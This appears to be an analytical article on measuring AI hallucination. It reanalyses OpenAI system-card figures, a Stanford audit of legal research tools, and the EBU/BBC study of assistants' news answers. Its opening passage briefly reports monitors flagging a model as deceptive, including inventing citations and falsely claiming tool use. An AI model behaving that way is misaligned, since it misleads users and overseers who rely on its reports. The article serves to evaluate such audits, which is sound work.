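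The same card reports that automated monitors read GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning in large samples of live conversations from a pre-release trial and classed the model as deceptive 1.6% of the time. Deception here includes inventing facts or citations and making false claims about using tools. OpenAI does not give the monitors' false-alarm rate with this figure. If the monitors wrongly flagged 1.6% of honest answers, they would produce the same result for a model that never deceived anyone.

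OpenAI's 2026 cards moved towards harder conversations. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) used three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. By the grader's count, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. OpenAI says these rates do not reflect how often errors occur in production, and the hallucination section reports no human validation.

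OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only conversations that users had flagged. It measures whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the section does not describe the grader or any human check of it. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also has a section on flagged cases.

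Flagged conversations are a good test of whether OpenAI has fixed known errors, but they can exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of questions, but on different ones. On the questions users flagged because the old model failed, the old model could fail every time and the new one hardly ever, even though the two are equally reliable overall. This bias affects the comparison with Sol only to the extent that the flagged errors came from Sol or from models with similar weaknesses.

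Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave the model's best score across effort settings. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The best score across several settings can be higher than the score at the setting most people use, so an auditor should also choose the setting before testing and have the experts label answers produced with it.

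## An audit of legal research tools, tested

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial research tools and GPT-4 202 legal questions and scored every answer by hand. They found hallucinations in 33% of answers from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 17% of answers from its main competitor, Lexis+ AI. Both companies have since released newer products, so these rates are out of date. The study is still a good test case because it reports detailed counts and labelling rules.

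### The questions and the products

LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's AI-Assisted Research search cases, statutes and regulations. Thomson Reuters also sells Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only guides and articles written by the company's own lawyers. GPT-4 had no search, and the researchers used it through an API with instructions to cite cases and avoid hedging, so its results are a baseline for a model without retrieval, not a measurement of ChatGPT as lawyers used it.

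The questions fell into four groups:

- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam practice tests;
- 70 on law that differs between courts or had recently changed;
- 22 with a false premise, e.g. a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels;
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

The researchers registered the questions before testing, so they could not pick the ones that produced failures. They later reworded 15 of them. Without those 15, the hallucination rates are 31% for Westlaw and 16% for Lexis+ AI, so the edits did not create the gap.

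### What counted as a hallucination

The labellers first decided whether an answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. Any false statement, even an irrelevant one, made the whole answer incorrect. If the answer was correct, they then judged its citations.

| Correctness | Citations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded: applicable sources back the key statements | Accurate |
| Correct | Misgrounded: a cited source does not back the statement | Hallucinated |
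| Correct | Ungrounded: key statements have no citation | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | Not judged | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | Not judged | Incomplete |

The resulting hallucination rate can be higher or lower than the rate of unsupported answers. A correct answer without citations is unsupported, but the audit counts it as incomplete, not as a hallucination. An answer that relies on an overruled case, like the answer about *Casey*, can be fully supported by the retrieved text and still count as a hallucination.

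The stricter rule suits lawyers, who need to know what the law is now. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that a legal claim is reliable only if a source authorises it for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court. But the labellers did not judge the citations of incorrect answers, so an auditor cannot use the counts to calculate the rate of unsupported answers.

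Later papers sometimes leave out this definition when they quote the results. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) says the study found fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses from the legal tools and GPT-4. That range covers every kind of false statement and misused source, and it excludes GPT-4, whose rate was 43%.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

The percentages below follow from the published counts.

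| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 | 37 | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 | 51 | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 | 128 | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 17 | 87 (43%) | 47% |

The gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI is 16 points. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 8 to 24 points. The gap remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all six pairs of products.

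The researchers put the same questions to every product, so a paired analysis would be more appropriate. The paper gives each product's failures for 15 types of question, but not how often Westlaw and Lexis+ AI failed on the same question. Given the counts by type, the two products could have failed together on at most 29 questions. The paired interval would run from about 10 to 22 points with 29 shared failures, and from about 6 to 25 points with none. Both intervals exclude zero. The researchers have published the labels for a random half of the questions, so anyone could run McNemar's test on those.

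The mix of questions does not explain the gap either. Westlaw had the higher rate in all four groups: 34% against 20% on general research, 41% against 19% on differing or changing law, 23% against 18% on false premises, and 17% against 3% on simple facts. Reweighting the groups would change the size of the gap but not its direction. Treating the 15 question types as clusters, to allow for other types the researchers might have chosen, widens the interval to about 5 to 27 points.

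### Could labelling errors explain it?

Three people shared the labelling. A fourth then labelled 48 of the answers independently, using only the written instructions, and agreed with the original label on 41 (85.4%, with a 95% interval of about 73% to 93%). Kappa was 0.77.

This is good agreement for difficult material, but it doesn't show whether the labellers were equally accurate on each product. If the 48 answers were evenly divided, only 12 came from each product. Agreement on 10 of those 12 would be compatible with a true agreement rate from 55% to 95%.

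Labelling errors may have differed between products. The paper does not mention hiding the products' names from the labellers. The researchers also labelled Westlaw's answers later than the others, and the labellers could have become stricter by then. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the team's own summary, first appeared on May 23, 2024, and added Westlaw a week later.

Westlaw had 32 more hallucinated answers than Lexis+ AI. To create the whole gap, the labellers would have to have made one of these sets of mistakes, with none in the other direction to offset them:

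- 32 false alarms among Westlaw's 66 hallucinated answers (48%);
- 32 missed hallucinations among Lexis+ AI's 131 accurate answers (24%);
- 16 of each (24% and 12%).

The interval for independent samples would include zero if about 17 of Westlaw's answers had been wrongly labelled as hallucinations. When the researchers added Westlaw, they rechecked every hallucination label and got nearly identical results, which makes a large number of false alarms less likely. But this recheck could not reveal hallucinations that the labellers had missed in Lexis+ AI's answers.

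If 15% of the labels were wrong, in line with the overall rate of disagreement, there would be about 59 mistakes across the two products, and at least 46 of them would have to favour Lexis+ AI to create the whole gap. Labelling errors could easily have changed the gap by several points, but they probably don't explain all of it.

### Longer answers

Leaving out refusals, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. Magesh and colleagues suggest length as one reason for Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. If errors were independent and equally common per word, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise from 17% to about 26% at Westlaw's length. Length would then account for about 9 points of the 16-point gap.

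The remaining 7-point gap has an interval from about −3 to 17, so this comparison does not establish that Westlaw makes more errors per word. Without the incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI's 21% would become 31% at Westlaw's length, compared with Westlaw's actual 44%. The remaining 13-point gap has an interval from about 1 to 25, which excludes zero. The second comparison matches the word counts better, because they also leave out refusals, but the evidence is weak in both cases.

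Length is not the only factor, because Ask Practical Law AI gave the shortest answers (175 words on average) and hallucinated in 46% of its complete ones. The types of error also differed. The researchers attributed 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations at least partly to faulty reasoning, compared with 28% of Lexis+ AI's. That is about 40 answers against 10, a difference almost as large as the whole gap between the two tools. Poor retrieval contributed to a similar number for each, about 13 for Westlaw and 16 for Lexis+ AI.

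Westlaw often found relevant cases but misstated what they held. One of its answers included the claim that, under *Robers v. United States*, a lender that receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The Supreme Court held the opposite. Longer answers give a tool more opportunities for this kind of mistake, but a tool that is worse at interpreting cases would also make more of them.

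A later study shows that answer length can hide differences in how reliable a system's claims are. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that researchers had built from standard components. On questions about the EU's data protection law, two of the systems each had at least one hallucinated claim in 20.1% of their answers. One used GPT-5 and made 17.9 claims per answer, of which 1.5% were hallucinated. The other used GPT-4 and made 6.9 claims per answer, of which 3.0% were hallucinated. A lawyer who reads whole answers would find hallucinations in the same share of them with either system, although the GPT-5 system's claims were more reliable.

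### Why Ask Practical Law AI's 17% is misleading

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI each hallucinated on 34 questions. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, according to the paper's text (63% based on the counts). It gave no complete answers to the 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, presumably because its guides rarely cover such details. These incomplete answers lower its overall hallucination rate.

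Of the 74 complete answers it gave, 34 contained a hallucination. That rate is 25 points above Lexis+ AI's rate for complete answers, with an interval of about 12 to 38 points assuming independence. The two products completed different sets of questions, so comparing them only on questions both completed would be fairer, and the public half of the labels makes that possible. Lexis+ AI also answered more than three times as many questions accurately.

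### The companies' objections

The first version of the study included Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong product for researching cases and statutes (LawSites, 2024). Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the first results came out.

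The researchers therefore tested Westlaw on May 23–27, 2024, and the other products between March 22 and April 22. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April and expected it to perform better, so the 16-point gap compares Westlaw in late May with a version of Lexis+ AI that customers could no longer choose. The gap is good evidence about the versions tested, but a lawyer choosing between the products that June would have needed a new test.

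LexisNexis also said that the study defined hallucination more broadly than it did. The company promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could keep this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. Writing for Thomson Reuters in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) similarly preferred the word "errors" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. The objection to the word is reasonable, but it does not explain the gap, because the researchers applied the same definition to both companies' products.

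LexisNexis had objections to the audit but still promoted the finding that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters considered that comparison unfair.

Thomson Reuters also disputed Westlaw's 42% accuracy rate. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company's internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Accuracy could well be higher on customers' questions, because the researchers chose difficult ones and say their rate does not estimate accuracy in everyday use.

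But a different mix of the study's question types could not produce 90%, because Westlaw's best result on any type was 70%, apart from two questions about a fictional judge. Either customers ask much easier questions within each type, or the company used a more lenient definition of accuracy. Outsiders cannot tell which without the questions and labels from the internal tests.

### What later tests show

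Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested four products in July 2025 on 200 questions from law firms. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing which product had written it. The three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) averaged 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT averaged 80%. Differences this small are probably within sampling error. The legal tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources.

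ChatGPT could search the web in this test, so its score is not comparable with GPT-4's 2024 score. The new score suggests that the older result, for a model without search, is a poor guide to general assistants that can search.

Vals AI awarded up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor factual errors could still earn two, so these scores are not error rates. An average of 80% could mean that 20% of answers scored zero and the rest were perfect, or that 60% scored two points and 40% were perfect. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* nevertheless concludes from the scores that about one answer in five contains errors.

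The choice of products is another problem. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If companies with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will look better than those of the market as a whole.

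LLRX also describes a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which 127 law students completed legal tasks. The students' work contained hallucinations at about the same rate with Vincent AI (a legal tool with retrieval) as with no AI. Using o1-preview, an OpenAI model without retrieval, introduced hallucinations. The trial measured finished work, from which some students may have removed errors that the tool made.

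Das and colleagues reported in August 2026 that retrieval had not eliminated hallucination in research systems. Their best system, GPT-5 with keyword search, made at least one hallucinated claim in 20% of its answers on EU data protection law and 8% of its answers on a national civil code. They also report stricter rates that count only contradicted claims, but for some systems these are higher than the ordinary rates. That should be impossible if both came from the same labels, so the stricter rates are hard to interpret.

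None of these tests gives a current rate for Westlaw or Lexis. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that Lexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw released CoCounsel that August, both newer than the products in the 2024 study. It also describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in briefs that a law office had prepared with CoCounsel. The briefs cited real cases, so checking that the citations existed would not have caught these errors.

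## An audit of news answers, tested

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked four AI assistants about the news and had journalists rate the answers. The BBC led the study and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated it. The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the answers, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The rate was 76% for Gemini and between 30% and 37% for Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity. These rates are out of date, since ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the study is still a good test case because one of its gaps is far too large to be chance and another is small enough to doubt.

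### The questions, the products and the raters

The BBC and EBU took 30 core questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They favoured questions that most of the broadcasters had published something about, and did not consider difficulty. Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions and four asked them in English. Finland's Yle worked in both Finnish and Swedish, so the 22 broadcasters produced 23 sets of ratings, in 14 languages.

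The broadcasters put each question to the free version of each assistant in a new chat, with default settings. This could have produced 2,760 answers, but refusals, failed attempts and absent raters reduced the number to 2,709. Some broadcasters also asked questions about local news, but the headline figures exclude those answers.

The project anonymised the assistants before 271 journalists rated the answers. Some journalists may still have recognised an assistant by its style, because Copilot wrote the shortest answers and Perplexity sometimes attached long lists of links. The journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising, and context, each as "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, describes a significant issue as one that could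 materially mislead the user.

The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each prompt began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants handled their content. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites also lifted the blocks while collecting the answers. The blocks may matter a lot. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked assistants questions drawn from BBC stories. In February 2026, GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The researchers attribute this partly to the BBC's restrictions.

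| Significant issues | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated | 675 | 678 | 681 | 675 |
| Any criterion | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 104 (15%) | 160 (24%) | 101 (15%) | 483 (72%) |
| Factual accuracy | 124 (18%) | 135 (20%) | 111 (16%) | 94 (14%) |
| Context | 157 (23%) | 68 (10%) | 66 (10%) | 85 (13%) |
| Direct quotes, in answers with any | 8 of 190 (4%) | 28 of 262 (11%) | 33 of 311 (11%) | 59 of 290 (20%) |

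The sourcing row comes closest to measuring support, and the accuracy row comes closest to measuring correctness. However, sourcing also covers unsuitable sources, such as an eBay listing that Gemini cited in an answer about Chinese exports.

### Gemini's 48-point gap in sourcing

Gemini's rate of significant sourcing issues was 48 percentage points higher than ChatGPT's, with a 95% interval of about 43 to 53 points if the answers were independent. They were not independent, because they were clustered by broadcaster, but clustering cannot explain a gap this large. Even if each broadcaster had given all of an assistant's answers the same rating, leaving only 23 independent ratings per assistant, the interval would be about 23 to 73 points.

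Missing links explain part of the gap. The EBU counted every answer without a link to specific content as having a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers, or about 284, had no such link. That rule fits the principle that an answer without sources is unsupported, but it combines giving no source with citing a source that does not back the claim, which the toolkit lists as separate problems.

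Of Gemini's approximately 391 answers with links, about 199 (51%) had a significant sourcing issue. ChatGPT's comparable rate is at most 24%, because excluding answers without links, which all count as failures, can only lower it. The gap is therefore at least 27 points. The BBC's own results also suggest that missing links do not fully explain the gap. Only one of its 237 answers lacked a link, yet 47% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with 10–15% for the other assistants.

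The wording of the prompts may explain some of the rest. In 54% of Gemini's answers, journalists noted a phrase like "sources such as RTBF say" with a link to a different organisation or no link. For every other assistant, the figure was 4% or less. One Gemini answer attributed its information to NPR but listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. EBU suggests that asking for a named broadcaster's sources may have led to these phrases.

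The gap is real for the prompts the broadcasters used, but it could be smaller for someone who types only the question. The broadcasters could have measured the difference by asking a random subset of the questions without the request.

### Accuracy gives a different order

Gemini had the fewest significant issues with factual accuracy, 94 against 135 for ChatGPT. The gap is 6 percentage points, with an interval of 2 to 10 points assuming independence. An overall score would hide this advantage because Gemini's sourcing problems outweigh everything else in it.

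However, Gemini's lead depends partly on leaving out direct quotes, which journalists rated separately and on which Gemini did worst. When EBU combined the accuracy and quote ratings, all four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18–22% of answers. Gemini's lead also depends on where the journalists drew the line between minor and significant errors. They found "some issues" with accuracy in another 244 of Gemini's answers and 214 of ChatGPT's. Including these brings the rates to 50% for Gemini and 51% for ChatGPT.

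### Perplexity and ChatGPT

Perplexity had at least one significant issue in 30% of its answers and ChatGPT in 36%. If all the answers were independent, the gap would be about 2.4 standard errors, with a confidence interval from 1 to 11 points. That would usually count as statistically significant, but only just. The published rates are rounded, so the unrounded gap could be anywhere from 5 to 7 points, and at 5 points the interval would touch zero. The gap would also not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all six pairs of assistants.

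Clustering weakens the evidence further. The study has about 680 answers per assistant but only 30 core questions, and some questions were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. An assistant with an outdated fact can also repeat the same mistake in several languages.

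Each question has about 23 answers from each assistant, so a correlation of 0.02 within questions among the differences between the two assistants would give a design effect of about 1.45, which is enough for the interval to include zero. A correlation of about 0.016 within broadcasters would also be enough.

Every broadcaster rated all four assistants on the same questions, so a strict newsroom raises all four rates, and much of that effect cancels out in the gap between any two. If the correlation between Perplexity's and ChatGPT's results were 0.2, the standard error of their gap would fall from about 2.5 to 2.3 points.

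The cancelling would be more complete if the same journalist rated all four answers to a question, but EBU does not describe how newsrooms divided the work. The 271 journalists rated an average of about 11 answers each, including answers to the local questions.

The EBU's published totals do not show which effect is larger. A simple check would be to calculate the gap separately for each of the 23 sets of ratings. If there were no ties, a Perplexity lead in at least 17 of them would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.03).

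The evidence on sourcing alone is firmer. Perplexity's rate was 9 points below ChatGPT's, with an interval of about 5 to 13 points assuming independence. That interval would include zero only if the design effect were more than 4. A reader who cares about sources therefore has better grounds for preferring Perplexity's mid-2025 version than the overall scores suggest.

### The line between minor and significant

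Raters found a significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of some kind in 81%, so 36% had only minor issues. If raters had rated one in six of these answers as having a significant issue, the overall rate of significant issues would have risen by 6 points, as much as the gap between Perplexity and ChatGPT.

Many cases were open to argument. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", whereas the source suggested he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster's journalist considered the difference very relevant, but another journalist might have called it minor. The Dutch broadcaster objected to ChatGPT's phrase "positive steps" against climate change because some people would see the measures as inadequate or harmful. Other newsrooms might have accepted the phrase as ordinary English.

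Changing what counts as a problem can change a large gap too. If "some issues" with sourcing also count, Gemini's rate rises from 72% to 84% and ChatGPT's from 24% to 58%. The gap shrinks from 48 points to 26, but Gemini is still clearly worse.

The broader count may be closer to an unsupported answer rate, in which one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer. By that count, up to 56% of all answers could have failed, compared with the 31% that had a significant sourcing issue. The exact figure is unknown because some minor issues concerned irrelevant or unsuitable sources rather than unsupported claims.

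### Why broadcasters' rates ran from 26% to 67%

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. With about 118 answers each, chance alone would usually keep a broadcaster within 9 points of the average, between about 36% and 54%. Three other causes could have contributed:

- **Language.** Assistants may find fewer good sources in Georgian or Lithuanian than in English, or handle the language less well.
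- **Products.** The same assistant may retrieve different pages depending on the user's location, the broadcaster named in the prompt and how easily it can read that broadcaster's website.
- **Raters.** Some newsrooms may have called an issue significant where others would have called it minor.

The study cannot separate the effects of language, source and grader, because each broadcaster asked the questions in its own language, named itself in the prompt and used its own journalists to grade the answers. If the Lithuanian rate was high, the cause could be the language, LRT's website or its journalists' grading standards. The EBU says it did not design the study to compare countries or languages, and that differences in how newsrooms applied the scale probably contributed to the variation.

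There is some evidence of a difference in the products. Answers in English were more likely than answers in general to include a direct link, and rater strictness cannot explain this because software can detect a link. But this evidence only covers whether a link is present, so we can infer little from it about the rest of the range.

Comparing the rates from BBC, CBC, NPR and Deutsche Welle, which all worked in English, would help show whether language explains the differences. If their rates varied as much as those of all 23 sets, language could not be the main cause. A more direct test would be to have every newsroom rate the same 20 English answers, so that any difference in the results would come from the raters. This would take a lot of work, since journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

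Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's stories from six BBC language services. Software, instead of raters, checked each choice against the correct option. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages, including French, Arabic and English.

The gap for Hindi could come from the questions, since each language had its own, but it cannot come from strict journalists. BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education stories, on which the models did worse in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic reduced the gap but did not remove it. The small differences among the other languages suggest that raters may account for much of the range in the broadcasters' study. The evidence is weak because Suzgun and colleagues tested newer models and did not score sourcing or context.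 A future study could combine the two designs by translating the same questions and scoring the answers against a common key.

EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) claims more than these results support. Its headline says this happens "45% of the time – regardless of language or territory". Every broadcaster found many significant issues, but a range from 26% to 67% is poor evidence that language or territory makes no difference. The 45% also includes answers whose only fault was a missing link or too little context. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% introduced a significant inaccuracy or misquotation.

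### What the checks could and could not catch

Project teams at each broadcaster rechecked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant, to confirm that it was clearly evidenced and correctly classified. EBU and the BBC then reviewed the data again. These checks should have removed many false alarms. The methodology does not describe a similar review of the answers that journalists had passed, so the rechecking was largely limited to flagged issues and would have left missed errors in place.

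By the journalists' own standard, the 45% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. How this affects the gaps between assistants depends on whether journalists missed errors equally often for each one. Suppose ChatGPT and Perplexity both had a significant issue in 40% of their answers. If journalists caught 90% of ChatGPT's and 75% of Perplexity's, the measured rates would be 36% and 30%, the same as those published. Perplexity's long lists of links could plausibly have made its errors harder to find, although nobody has tested this.

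The methodology reports no agreement statistic and does not mention two journalists rating the same answer independently. The journalists received written and video briefings that explained the scale with examples, but the study does not show how consistently they applied it.

Other research suggests that agreement on news claims can be low even among specialists. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had fact-checking experts judge whether about 300 claims from AI answers held up. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was only 0.39. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard, e.g. whether the evidence was enough to support a claim about what "most states" openly say. Agreement was much higher on concrete questions, at 0.83 for the type of source an answer cited. The broadcasters' ratings may likewise have agreed more on missing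 links than on context.

The raters also had a stake in the subject, since they were judging how AI products treated their employers' work. CBC/Radio-Canada, whose English and French services both took part, is among the media organisations suing OpenAI. Anonymising the assistants limits the effect of this bias on the gaps between them, but a general suspicion of AI could have raised all four rates.

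### From 51% to 37% at the BBC

The BBC had run a smaller study in December 2024. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that BBC journalists with expertise in the topics reviewed 362 answers to 100 questions and found significant issues in 51% of them. In the 2025 study, the BBC found significant issues in 37% of 237 answers, which included answers to its own additional questions.

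If the answers are treated as independent, the 14-point fall has an interval of about 6 to 22 points (z ≈ 3.4). Each question produced up to four answers, one per assistant, but answers to the same question would have to be very strongly correlated for chance to explain the fall. The fall is probably not due to chance, although better products may not be the cause.

The two rounds used different questions. Because so many broadcasters had to agree on the core questions in 2025, the organisers chose them further in advance, so fewer stories were still developing when the assistants answered. Assistants are known to struggle with developing stories, so the second set was probably easier. The BBC also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in 2024 to free versions in 2025, which could have had the opposite effect. EBU also mentions small differences in method and definitions,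 and describes the comparison as giving a sense of direction.

Some parts of the improvement are better established than others. The share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, but the interval for the drop runs from about −1 to 13 points, which includes no change. The share with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, well beyond what chance would explain. The number of answers with no direct links fell from 25 to 1. A change in the raters' strictness could not have produced that last drop, although the change of questions might have.

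To test whether assistants have improved, the BBC could mix saved answers from 2024 with new answers to the same questions and have the same journalists rate them without knowing the year. They would judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it, as they did in 2025. This would remove any difference in strictness between the two rounds, and questions about settled events would be equally hard in both.

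### Later rounds and newer tests

In October 2025 the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No later round appears to have come out by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

Newer tests by other researchers also find that good sourcing and accuracy do not always go together. Wilde and colleagues tested four models on 3,135 prompts in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim, compared with only 9% for GPT-5.5, which had a lower source score. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave sources least often of the six models but was the third most accurate.

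The gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be due to chance, but it depends on an automated judge's labels. The judge used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 helped label its own answers. The judge also tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. Claude's answers contained about 17 checkable claims on average and GPT-5.5's about 14, so the judge had more chances to reject one of Claude's. The judge's published accuracy was calculated across answers from several companies' models, so it does not show how much of the gap is real.
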